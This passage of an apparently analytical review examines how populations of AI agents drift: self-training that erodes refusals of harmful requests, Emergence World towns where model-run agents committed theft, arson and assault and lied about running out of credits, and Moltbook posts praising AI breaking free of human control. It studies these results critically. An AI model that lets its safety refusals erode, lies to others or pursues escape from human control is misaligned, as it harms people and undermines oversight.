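
| Measure | Updating weights | Updating memory |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | rose steadily | rose more slowly |
| Harmfulness, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme) | rose from 3.6 to 4.1 | rose less |
| Truthfulness | fell | fell more steeply |

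Wang and colleagues give before-and-after numbers only for harmfulness in the first system, and plot the other scores as curves. The starting score of 3.6 means the attacks already drew fairly harmful answers before any self-training, so the experiment did not test whether a safe group stays safe.

They also describe no control group. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless, so the decline might also have occurred with outside data. *SEABench* (2026) compared self-evolving agents with matched agents that did not evolve and found the evolving ones significantly more vulnerable. Testing the claim about isolation would require a third group that evolves with outside input.

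It is also unclear how isolated the two systems were. The first follows *Dr. Zero*, by Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), whose agents rely on an external search engine. The second follows *EvolveR*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose agent can consult an outside knowledge base and earns rewards for matching reference answers. Wang and colleagues call their versions closed but do not explain what replaced these sources. Neither system learns the way the theorem assumes. The first uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, and the second stores summaries.

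### The examples from Moltbook

The forum examples are weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues describe posts in which agents joined an invented religion called "Crustafarianism", praised a call for AI to break free of human control, and discussed the destruction of civilisation. They don't report how they chose these posts, how many others they read, or whether such posts became more common over time, so the examples show that the behaviour occurs but not that the population is moving toward it.

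Some examples fit the theory poorly. When an agent posted what looked like a secret access key, others joined in the joke but also warned against using the key and recommended replacing it. One bot answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeating the same bland compliment. This kind of repetition can occur without training, as the conversations between copies of Claude showed.

Moltbook is not an isolated society either. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), people take part in the forum through their AI assistants, so an alarming post may reflect an owner's instructions. Wang and colleagues also do not show that any agent's model was trained on the posts.

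### Safety can fall without isolation

Better evidence comes from single agents that learn from their own experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on real software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests beforehand and 54.4% afterward.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) report a similar decline from updating weights. They trained three small models from different families with two self-training methods. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps, and the rate then levelled off.

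In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. Their agents stored memories only of harmless tasks, yet all seven models became more likely to carry out harmful requests. In one test with a web browser, the rate at which GPT-4o carried out such requests rose from 37% to 51%. With an equally long prompt that contained no memories, the rate was 38%, so prompt length did not explain the increase. The memories showed the agents how to complete tasks but not when to decline them. The rate levelled off at first, but rose further in runs of more than 800 steps.

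Safety fell in every model tested, so the drift is directional. Liu and colleagues trained models on problems the models had generated themselves, but the agents in the other two studies learned from outside tasks, so isolation cannot be the general cause. More likely, safety fell because the agents learned to complete tasks and had little or no practice at refusing. None of these experiments shows what interaction between agents would add.

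Liu and colleagues also found a way to prevent most of the decline. They identified the internal features that control refusals, less than 2% of the total, and added a training penalty for changing them. Refusal rates stayed above 95%, even in runs of 5,000 steps, and the models' abilities improved about as much as before. The penalty needs a record of the original model but no new human feedback. The paper gives two values for the penalty's strength, 0.1 and 0.8. At the higher value, one model refused up to 18% of harmless requests.

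Such a record is hard to reconcile with the claim that isolated groups must become unsafe. Wang and colleagues' training procedure excludes it because agents learn only from new samples. But if the record counts as part of the group's state, a group that keeps one still meets their definition of isolation. In this case, continued self-training did not destroy refusal of one set of harmful requests, though such refusal is only part of safety.

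### Which outside input would help?

Few deployed populations are isolated. People give agents tasks and reject bad work, agents search the web and run code, and developers release new models trained partly on human data. An outside input can halt a decline in safety only if it contains the right kind of information.

Li and colleagues state this condition for learning in general. An outside signal must carry information about the goal that the agents lack, and it must not change along with them. Their examples include proof checkers, software tests and judge models that never update. A software test is not enough for safety, because it shows whether a program works but not whether the agent should have written it. By contrast, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains a model to play both attacker and defender while a verifier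 rewards safe behaviour, and this training made the model more resistant to attacks.

Wang and colleagues propose several remedies, some of which meet this condition better than others. Human reviewers can supply new information about safety, and returning to an earlier safe version restores information the group has lost. Making the agents' output more random may preserve variety, but it adds no information about human standards. Deleting old memories could remove safe habits as well as unsafe ones. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals reduced harmful behaviour, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

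The amount of correction matters as well. Suppose each round of self-training destroys 1% of an agent's refusals, while an outside check restores a fraction c of those that are missing. The refusal rate then settles at

c/(c + 0.01).

If the check restores 1% of the missing refusals per round, the agent's refusal rate on harmful requests falls until it reaches 50%. To keep the rate at 95%, the check would have to restore 19% of the missing refusals per round.

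## Five simulated towns over fifteen days

The agents in the self-training experiments changed because their weights or stored strategies changed. In Emergence World, a simulation built by the American company Emergence AI, the models stay fixed, and agents change only through their memories, their relationships and the rules they vote for. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe five towns of ten agents each that ran in parallel for 15 days. They argue that how agents change depends on which other agents they live with, and that a town's eventual outcome is visible within its first week.

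### How the towns worked

Every town had the same map of more than 40 places, the same ten characters and the same starting conditions. Four towns each ran on a different model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues didn't use each company's best model, to limit costs.

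Agents had more than 120 tools for moving around, sending messages, publishing, searching the web and running code. Some tools worked only in certain places. For example, agents could vote only at the town hall. Each agent kept a record of events, a diary and a list of its relationships. All the towns received live news and New York's current weather.

Agents needed credits to recharge their energy. They started with three and could earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. An agent died if its energy ran out or if the others voted to remove it. A proposal passed once 70% of agents supported it, including its author, so in a town of ten it needed six votes besides the author's. Proposals could change the constitution, create tools, or add and remove agents.

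The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but every agent had tools for all three. The prompt listed punching as a way to restore "influence", one of an agent's four needs, before adding that violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's role description recommended "physical confrontations". Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas, so the crime figures partly show how each model handles conflicting instructions.

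### What happened in each town

The crime totals and durations below come from Emergence AI's May 2026 announcement of *Emergence World*. The figures for survivors and constitutional articles come from the paper. *Five Worlds, Five Fates* (Tyl, 2026) reproduces the company's count of proposals.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors | Duration | Proposals made | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
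| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 15 days | 58 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 15 days | 26 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | about 4 days | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | up to 7 days | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 days | 59 | 15 |

The published figures do not include how many proposals passed, but the vote counts limit how many could have passed. Claude agents cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour. Those roughly 325 supporting votes were enough to pass at most 54 of the 58 proposals. By the same calculation, at most 19 of the Gemini town's 26 proposals passed. GPT-5-mini agents never voted, so they passed none.

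Emergence AI interprets the 98% as rubber-stamping. However, a proposal passed automatically at its sixth supporting vote, so agents who had not yet voted could no longer oppose it. The Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests voting often ended this way. The 98% may therefore overstate how much the agents agreed.

### How to count crimes

Akkil and colleagues count only successful punches, thefts and acts of arson as crimes. They leave out threats, although the crime indicator in Emergence AI's *Emergence World* repository on GitHub includes intimidation. Different definitions may explain why the paper's breakdown of the mixed town adds up to 237 offences, while the company's announcement gives 352.

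Lying is not a crime under this definition either. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search for lies, then checked its findings against the towns' records. In the Claude town, which had no crimes, they confirmed 18 cases of agents falsely claiming to have run out of credits, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. These figures count a lie told to five agents as five cases, so the 18 in the Claude town came from a few episodes.

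All the crime totals are cumulative, so they can only rise or stay level, even in a town that is becoming more peaceful. A constant crime rate produces a straight upward line. The Gemini town's total was still rising on the last day, but this does not show that its agents were getting worse.

A cumulative total also depends on how many agents are alive to commit crimes. The rate per living agent corrects for this:

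r = C/(A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T),

where C is the number of crimes in a period of T days and A_t is the number of agents alive on day t. All ten Gemini agents lived for 15 days, so their rate was 683/150, or about 4.6 crimes per agent per day. If all ten Grok agents had lived for four days, their rate would have been 183/40, also about 4.6. The Gemini town had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but mainly because it lasted almost four times as long.

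The Grok rate is approximate. Some agents probably died before the fourth day, which would make the true rate higher. But the town's log has entries on six calendar dates, and if all ten agents had lived for six full days, the rate would be only 3.1. Crimes per 100 actions support the comparison, at 5.3 in the Gemini town and 4.6 in the Grok town.

To find drift within a town, researchers would have to calculate the crime rate for each day. Akkil and colleagues describe the Gemini town's cumulative crimes as rising almost in a straight line, which implies a fairly steady rate.

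### Why crime stopped rising in the mixed town

According to Emergence AI, the mixed town's crime total rose steeply until 8 April, the eleventh date in the log, and levelled off once seven agents had died. If all ten agents were alive until then, they committed about 3.2 crimes each per day. At that rate, the three survivors would have added nearly 60 more over the next six days, so the smaller population alone can't explain why the total levelled off so sharply.

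Akkil and colleagues suggest that the town may have developed some internal restraint. But two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences in the paper's breakdown. If they were among the dead, selection, the first term of the Price equation, would have lowered the average offence rate even if no survivor changed its behaviour.

An agent named Mira may well have been among them. Emergence AI reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, but every town had a Mira. Tyl places the event in the Gemini town, but no agents died there or in the Claude town, and the GPT-5-mini agents never voted, so the vote must have taken place in the Grok town or the mixed one.

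### Do agents change with the company they keep?

Akkil and colleagues use the term "normative drift" for the idea that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Their evidence is that models committed crimes at different rates in the mixed town than in their own towns:

| Model | Crimes per 100 actions, own town | Crimes per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
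| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

The result for Claude attracted the most attention. Emergence AI announced that peaceful Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when placed among other models. The figure of 0.04 comes from three acts by one agent, Kade. On the tenth day, after Flora had twice burned both Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. The threat was not a crime by the paper's definition. The other Claude agent committed no offences.

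Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town and 4,122 in the mixed town. If three offences were scattered at random among these actions, all three would have a one-in-three chance of falling in the mixed town. Including the other nine agents in the Claude town would make chance a less likely explanation. But Kade committed all three offences in response to the same provocation, so they are closer to one event than to three independent ones.

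Kade may not have adopted a new norm, either. An agent whose way of responding never changed could still steal from someone who kept burning its home and leave everyone else alone. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so its behavior there doesn't show how it would have responded. Crimes against agents who had not harmed Kade, or crimes that continued after the dispute, would be better evidence of a new norm, but Kade committed neither.

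Grok agents changed much more. At the Grok town's crime rate, they would have committed about 105 crimes in the mixed town, but they committed ten. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the restraining influence of more peaceful neighbours. Fewer chains of retaliation could also explain it. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first day and Anchor hit back at once, but in the mixed town Anchor ran on Gemini.

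The characters differed as well. Grok played all ten in its own town but only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist in the mixed one. A fair comparison would use the same three characters in both towns. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because Kade committed 3.6 crimes per 100 actions in the Grok town. This is good evidence about one character, but it does not show how the scientist, the architect and the specialist behaved there.

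For Gemini, even the direction of the change depends on the measurement. Its three agents in the mixed town committed fewer crimes per action than the agents in the Gemini town, but they took more actions and committed more crimes each, averaging 73 compared with 68. Their individual rates ranged from 0.6 crimes per 100 actions for Anchor to 7.8 for Flora, a much wider spread than the gap between the two towns.

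Emergence AI also suggests that mixing models may limit runaway escalation, because the mixed town's results were intermediate. But a town with six agents from high-crime models and four from low-crime models would probably have an intermediate total even if the agents didn't influence one another.

### Does the first week reveal the outcome?

Akkil and colleagues write that the towns' crime totals diverged within the first week and that their outcomes were essentially fixed by then. They conclude that early warning looks achievable. Their daily figures allow a rough check, but they cover more than crime. A language model flagged every apparent violation, including failed attempts, lies and agents' mentions of past crimes.

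| Town | Flagged violations, first 7 dates | Flagged violations, all 17 dates | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 29 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| Mixed | 127 | 600 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 249 | 1,018 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 414 | 414 | 0 |

The ranking of the three towns that lasted did not change after the first week, but their totals were hard to forecast. At the first week's average pace, the Gemini town would have reached about 600 flagged violations and the mixed town 310, far below the real figures. Some of the later increase may be an artefact, because agents have more past crimes to mention as time goes on. In the Claude town, the first flag appeared on the tenth date, so a week of monitoring would have missed all the lies.

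The first week's violations do not predict survival either. All the agents survived in the town with the fewest violations and in the Gemini town, which had the second most. The mixed town had about half as many violations as the Gemini town in the first week but lost seven agents.

The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns had already died out by the end of the week, so two of the five outcomes were known by then and were not forecasts. Emergence AI's announcement also casts doubt on predictability, warning that agent societies can collapse too suddenly for people to monitor them and intervene in time. In the mixed town, daily flagged violations had never exceeded 47 before they jumped to 162 on the eleventh date.

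A more basic problem with the claim is that signals from the first week help predict the outcome only if identical towns can end differently, as identical discussion groups did in the experiments on mathematics and politics. If every run of a town ends the same way, the model's name is enough to predict the outcome before the run begins. A test would need many runs of one town whose runs end differently, with a forecasting rule developed on half of them and checked on the rest.

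### How many runs support the claims

Emergence AI ran each town "several times" but doesn't say how many, and it published figures from only one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues report that the numbers varied across runs but the general outcome was consistent. They describe their observations as illustrations, not causal claims.

How much this consistency means depends on how they classified the outcomes, and they assigned the labels themselves using loose criteria. They define "collapse" as losing more than half of the agents before the end, which happened in the Grok, mixed and GPT-5-mini towns. Yet they labelled the mixed town "complexity" and the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction", which by their definition requires an intact population.

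A single run can show that something is possible, such as a Claude agent stealing from another agent, but not how often it happens or whether a difference between two towns is due to their models. The ten agents are not ten independent tests, because each reacts to what the others do.

A few more runs would be enough to test a contrast as large as the one between Claude and Gemini. Suppose researchers ran each town five times and every Gemini run had more crimes than every Claude run. If the models did not differ, the chance of this result would be 1 in 252. With three runs each, it would be 1 in 20.

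To test for normative drift, researchers would need several mixed towns in which the models swap characters, so that they could compare how the same character, run by the same model, behaves among different neighbours. They could also place Claude agents among programmed neighbours that commit arson at a fixed rate, to separate retaliation from learning. Emergence World's operators can switch off the live news and weather, which would keep outside events from affecting some runs and not others.

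No outside team appears to have published a rerun or a reanalysis of the logs. In June 2026, Emergence AI announced a second season in its repository, with another mixed town and newer models from the same four companies, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but gave no results. It also listed the full record of tool calls from the first season as "coming soon". In September, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* still described the first season. Akkil and colleagues promise to release logs for only the representative runs. Others could use these to recalculate the crime rates, but not to check whether the other runs ended the same way.

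## Moltbook: looking for a common direction on a social network of AI agents

Each town in Emergence World had ten agents, and one company chose all their models. More than 175,000 agents with many different owners have posted on Moltbook. The platform gives researchers far more data than any simulated town, but only one run.

### Who posts on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Much as on Reddit, agents publish posts in topical forums called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. Holtz (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that agents take part through an API, an interface for programs, while people mostly watch. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the agents are also used elsewhere, for example as personal assistants or coding tools.

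The number of registered agents greatly overstates the number of active ones. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a million agents registered in the first week, and that the homepage later showed over 2.8 million. But only 175,886 had posted by mid-April, about 6% of the later total. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents in a larger collection of 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

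It is hard to tell how far people steer these agents. Owners choose the model and write its standing instructions. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that people may pose as agents. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ning Li that used the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous activity and found that people had started many of the viral episodes. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz about an exposed database with millions of API keys, which agents use to connect.

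Meta acquired Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* also cites. Agents kept posting, with a median of about 20,000 posts a day in March and April. The platform was still active in early August, when the observations in Kopteva's *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) ended.

### A stable centre with varied posts

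In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked whether taking part in Moltbook changes the agents. They studied 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents from the first 12 days, after removing any post that appeared more than 1,000 times. They converted each post into an embedding, here a list of 384 numbers, and tracked the average of each day's embeddings, called the centre (c).

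They compared centres using the cosine, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After the first few days, the cosine between any two days' centres was close to 1. But the average cosine between individual posts from different days stayed low, so agents kept writing about many different things.

These two results are compatible because differences between posts cancel out in the average. If every post's list has length 1, then

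average similarity of posts = (length of c₁) × (length of c₂) × (cosine between c₁ and c₂).

In Kopteva's data for April and May, the overall centre had a length of about 0.32. Posts collected at the same time had an average similarity of about 0.1, roughly the square of that length. Two days could therefore have identical centres even though two randomly chosen posts had little in common.

A cosine near 1 is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. If the centre turned by one degree a day, the cosine would still be 0.99 after eight days but zero after 90. Much of the similarity also comes from features that Moltbook posts always share. Kopteva found a cosine of about 0.96 between the centres of successive samples, typically taken six hours apart. When she subtracted the two-month average from each centre, the cosine fell to between 0.36 and 0.39.

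Li, Li and Zhou also measured the turnover of phrases of one to five words. The birth rate is the share of phrases in use that appeared for the first time that day, and the death rate is the share of the previous day's phrases that never appeared again. Birth rates fell after the initial burst but stayed above zero, while death rates rose and then fluctuated. The start and end dates of the record cause part of this pattern. Every phrase is new on the first day, and a phrase that agents last used on 6 February counts as dead even if they used it again on 10 February.

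The similarity between a post and its ten closest neighbours from the same day rose for three days and then levelled off, so posts did not keep gathering into tighter clusters. The early rise may only reflect the growing number of posts, because a post tends to have closer neighbours when there are more posts.

### Did agents shift in the same direction?

For each agent with at least ten posts, Li, Li and Zhou split the posts into an early and a late half and calculated the centre of each. The agent's shift, d, is the late centre minus the early one. They then compared it with d̄, the average shift of all these agents, and with C, the centre of all posts on the platform:

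| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | 1 − cos(early centre, late centre) | modest, and smaller for agents with more posts |
| Alignment with the average shift | cos(d, d̄) | centred near 0 |
| Movement toward the platform's centre | cos(late centre, C) − cos(early centre, C) | centred near 0 |

Individual agents therefore changed somewhat, but not visibly in the same direction. They were about as likely to move away from the platform's centre as toward it.

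The greater stability of active agents may be a sampling effect. Suppose an agent never changes, and the average similarity between two of its posts is 0.3. The measured change would still be about 0.32 with five posts in each half, but only about 0.04 with 50. Li, Li and Zhou acknowledge that small samples may explain the larger changes among less active agents.

### Votes, comments and two comparison groups

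An agent might still learn from the votes it receives. To test this, Li, Li and Zhou split an agent's posts into groups of ten. In each group, they found the centre of the three posts with the most votes and the centre of the three with the fewest. They then checked whether the next ten posts had moved toward the first centre and away from the second.

For comparison, they randomly shuffled the vote scores within each group and repeated the calculation. Shuffling keeps the agent's posts in order but removes any link between their content and popularity. If agents learned from votes, the real scores would show more movement than the shuffled ones. The two distributions were almost the same, and both were centred near zero.

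This test may have had little variation in vote scores to measure. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, found that the median vote score on Moltbook was zero, so the "popular" and "unpopular" posts in many groups may have had the same score.

In a second test, Li, Li and Zhou checked whether agents' posts became more like the posts they commented on. For each comment, they compared the target post with the agent's 20 posts before the comment and its 20 posts after. They repeated this with a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on. If an agent's similarity to both posts rises equally, a shared topic explains the change better than the comment does. The results for the target and random posts largely overlapped, so the comments had no clear effect.

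The comment test covers only unusually active agents, because it needs 40 posts from each and the average author had written between seven and eight. It also measures only later posts, so it could not detect agents adapting to one another within a comment thread.

The agents that attracted the most attention changed from day to day, so the population had no lasting leaders to pull it in one direction either. Li, Li and Zhou also published 45 posts asking for recommendations of notable users or posts, and only one received valid recommendations.

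### A common shift too small to see in individual agents

Alignments centred near zero rule out a strong common direction, but not a weak one. Suppose each of 10,000 agents shifts by a random vector of length 1 in 384 dimensions, plus a common shift of length 0.01. An agent's alignment with the common direction then averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of 1/√384, or about 0.05. This variation would hide the common shift on a graph of individual alignments.

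Researchers don't know the common direction in advance, so they have to compare each agent's shift with the average shift, which is itself noisy. The average of 10,000 random vectors still has a length of about 0.01. Because each agent contributes to this average, the mean alignment is about 0.010 without a common shift and 0.014 with one. Both would look like zero next to a spread of 0.05.

A split-half test is much more sensitive:

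1. Divide the agents at random into two halves.
2. Calculate the average shift in each half.
3. Calculate the cosine between the two averages.

If n is the number of agents in each half and δ is the length of the common shift, the expected cosine is approximately

nδ²/(nδ² + 1).

With n = 5,000 and δ = 0.01, the expected cosine is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. If there were no common shift, the cosine would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a result of 0.33 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. A common shift half as long would give about 0.11, which is close to the limit of what the test can detect.

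Such a small shift can still matter if it continues. After ten equal periods, the common part would move the population's average by 0.1, while independent random shifts would move it by only about 0.03.

The calculation assumes that the agents' random shifts are independent and distributed evenly over all 384 dimensions, but real texts vary more in some directions than in others. If the noise were confined to 30 dimensions, the spread of cosines expected by chance would be about 0.18, and a cosine of 0.33 would no longer be convincing. Researchers can estimate the real spread by repeating the test many times, each time swapping the early and late posts of randomly chosen agents, which reverses those agents' shifts.

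Ensuring that the two halves are independent is harder. If one person runs 500 similar agents, a random split will put about 250 in each half, and that alone will make the two averages agree. All agents with the same owner should therefore go into the same half, and any swap should apply to all of them. Even then, a positive result would not identify the cause, since a news story or a model upgrade could affect both halves.

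### Changed agents or different agents?

The average of a population can also change because its members do. Suppose researchers measure the hostility of posts in two periods. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average scores of posts by agents present in both periods. Newcomers write a share j of the posts in the second period, with an average score of n. Agents that later leave write a share k of the posts in the first period, with an average score of l. The change in the platform's average is exactly

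(a₂ − a₁) + j(n − a₂) − k(l − a₁).

The first term measures change within agents, and the other two measure the effects of agents joining and leaving. Suppose the average hostility of the agents that stay falls from 0.10 to 0.08. If newcomers write 40% of the later posts and average 0.20, and the agents that left averaged 0.10, the platform's average rises from 0.10 to 0.128. As with selection in the Price equation, the average can change without individual agents changing in the same direction.

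Li, Han and colleagues applied this distinction to 42 submolts from late January to early May. Each week, they measured how similar the posts in each submolt were to one another. Similarity rose significantly in 12 submolts and fell significantly in eight. It rose most in specialised submolts such as "usdc", which is named after a digital currency. In random samples from all 42 submolts, similarity fell by 0.003 a week.

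To check whether individual agents changed, Li, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis using only agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. None of the forums that had become more uniform showed a significant rise in uniformity among these agents. They conclude that newcomers choose forums that already suit them and that agents that fit in stay longer.

The evidence is better for the first half of this explanation. A newcomer's first post had an average similarity of 0.47 to the centre of its chosen forum, compared with 0.34 for a random other forum. Agents' public descriptions explained only 5.6% of the variation in this fit. However, an agent that read a forum and adapted before writing its first post would look the same as one that already suited it. Agents that fitted in stayed only about two days longer than those that didn't (3.69 weeks compared with 3.40).

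The study also found that vocabularies grew apart in 816 of the 861 possible pairs of forums. The pairs are not independent, because each forum belongs to 41 of them. Smaller samples of text make vocabularies look more different, so a decline in posting could explain part of the trend. The results may not apply to the whole platform, because Li, Han and colleagues excluded the "general" forum, where about 87% of all agents had been active.

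### Other causes of a trend

Following the same accounts does not guarantee that researchers are following the same agents. An owner can replace the model or rewrite its instructions while keeping the account name. These and other outside changes can all look like drift:

| Cause | How it can look like drift | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Joining and leaving | newcomers write differently from agents that leave | follow agents present throughout |
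| Model upgrades | many agents change in the same week | compare agents that use different models |
| Owners' edits | owners change instructions after a news story | obtain records of the instructions |
| Posts by people | people stage an event or follow a fashion | examine posting times and ownership |
| Spam | a few programs dominate the average | give each agent equal weight |
| Gaps in the data | the collector misses the busiest hours | compare with the platform's own totals |

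Model upgrades are especially hard to rule out. If 30% of agents use the same model and an upgrade makes their posts more positive by 0.1, the platform's average rises by 0.03 even though no agent has influenced another. A sudden step on the release date would point to an upgrade, but there may be no clear step if owners upgrade at different times. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) could attach model information to only about 35% of their data in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*.

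Li, Han and colleagues tried to remove the effect of model upgrades by subtracting each week's platform-wide average from every post. Similarity still rose in 32 of the 42 forums, and the rise was significant in 21. The subtraction removes changes that affect all forums equally, but it would not remove the effect of an upgrade in a forum where most agents use the upgraded model.

Feng and colleagues found that 96% of posts on 9 February were spam, consisting of machine-readable commands for a crypto token system called mbc-20. Li, Li and Zhou's data end the day before. Including one more day could have moved the centre sharply even if every other agent had written as before, depending on how much of the spam their filter removed. Gautam and colleagues estimate that their archive contains fewer than 10% of the posts from 9 February.

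A few agents can produce a large share of the activity even without a flood of spam. In the data from the first 12 days, three accounts wrote about a quarter of all comments, so a change in one owner's program could look like a change in the whole society.

### When a longer record reverses the trend

Kopteva's automatic instrument collected up to 750 posts several times a day and measured their average similarity. The monthly averages were 0.111 in April, 0.101 in May, 0.095 in June, 0.117 in July and 0.123 in early August. Similarity fell by 14% from April to June, so a researcher who stopped in June would have concluded that posts were becoming more varied. It then rose by 30% by early August, to above its April level.

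The early decline agrees with the fall that Li, Han and colleagues found in their samples from all forums, but their data end in May, before the reversal. Neither trend is a safe basis for a forecast, and Kopteva concludes that five monthly values are too few to show how long such changes last.

Her data also show that different measurements can suggest opposite conclusions. From April to May, posts became less similar on average, but agents' use of the 200 most common words became more concentrated, which on its own would suggest that the platform was becoming more uniform.

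Lin and colleagues studied how agents' use of individual words changed over eight weeks. On average, a word's typical context changed almost twice as much from week to week as it did on Reddit. For example, "crustafarian", the name for followers of the agents' invented religion, first appeared in contexts like those of "tenets" and later in contexts like those of "scripture" and "taoism".

They then tested whether words that changed a lot in one week also changed a lot in the next. The correlation was 0.17 on Moltbook, no higher than chance would produce, and 0.31 on Reddit. They suggest that agents do not build up shared meanings because conversations on the platform do not update the agents' models.

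However, the correlation uses only the size of each change, not its direction, so a word that moved steadily toward a new meaning in steps of random size would score about zero. The estimates are also rough, because each word had only seven weekly changes. The explanation is uncertain too, because Lin and colleagues assume that agents have no lasting memory of earlier conversations, whereas Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook as a platform whose agents do have memory.

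### Moving away from their personas

Feng and colleagues report what looks like a clear common direction. They measured how closely each agent's posts matched its public description before and after its most popular post. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts that were less like their descriptions afterward, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They conclude that social rewards draw agents away from their stated personas.

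This is consistent with the absence of a shared direction in the first 12 days. If a poetry agent and a finance agent both start writing about other things, each moves away from its own description, but their shifts can point in completely different directions. Measuring each agent's similarity to its own description would then show directional drift, but measuring how well the shifts align would not.

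The role of rewards is less certain. Feng and colleagues also found that an agent's posts became steadily less similar to its description during its first week, so comparing earlier and later posts would probably show a decline whichever post marked the boundary. Repeating the calculation with a randomly chosen post instead of the most popular one would show whether popularity adds to the decline. The token craze may also have contributed, because an agent that starts posting token commands stops sounding like its description.

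### Hostility and mood

Feng and colleagues found conflict in 13.7% of comments on hostile Moltbook posts and 3.6% of comments on other posts. Hostility could be spreading from posts to comments, but divisive topics would produce the same pattern. These figures also don't show whether the platform is becoming more hostile over time.

Gautam and colleagues tracked the emotional tone of posts for 78 days on a scale from −1 to +1. The daily average ranged from −0.04 to +0.46 in the first two weeks, then settled between 0.13 and 0.21 from late February. The overall trend was −0.00009 per day, or about −0.007 over the whole period. A single upgrade like the one in the earlier example would have had four times that effect. Tone is only a rough guide to hostility. The scoring software was also designed for human writing and may misread crypto slang such as "moon" and "pump".

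Moltbook could also influence agents through the training of new models. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-14B on posts and comments from the platform's first 12 days, and the model's truthfulness score fell from 0.366 to 0.187. If a developer trained a new model on such text and agents' owners adopted it, the agents' behaviour could change suddenly, and in the platform's data this would look like any other model upgrade.

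## Pricing algorithms in real markets

Economists can estimate what sellers would charge under competition, so prices are easier to judge than posts on Moltbook, where nobody can calculate what the agents would post if they did not influence one another. Hotels and airlines have used pricing software for decades, and many online shops and petrol stations now use programs that respond to their rivals' prices. These programs have separate owners and compete in thousands of local markets, which are closer to repeated runs of an experiment than a single social network is.

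### Competitive and monopoly prices

At the competitive price, no seller can earn more by changing its own price while the others keep theirs. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' combined profit.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers of similar products that cost 1 each to make. Scaled to 100 customers per period, their demand formula gives these profits:

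| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive price) | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly price) | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

Both sellers do well at 1.92, but each can gain 7.4 in one period by undercutting the other. If this leads to even one period at the competitive price, the seller who undercut first loses 11.5 compared with staying at 1.92. Retaliation can therefore keep prices high, as long as the sellers can see each other's prices and value future profit enough.

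Calvano and colleagues measure the result with the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is the sellers' average profit, π_N is their profit under competition and π_M is their profit at the monopoly price. Suppose the competitive profit is 100, the monopoly profit is 150 and the observed profit is 140. The profit gain is then 40/50, or 0.8. A value below 1 does not always mean that prices are below the monopoly level, because sellers that charge too much also lose profit.

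### Learning to retaliate by trial and error

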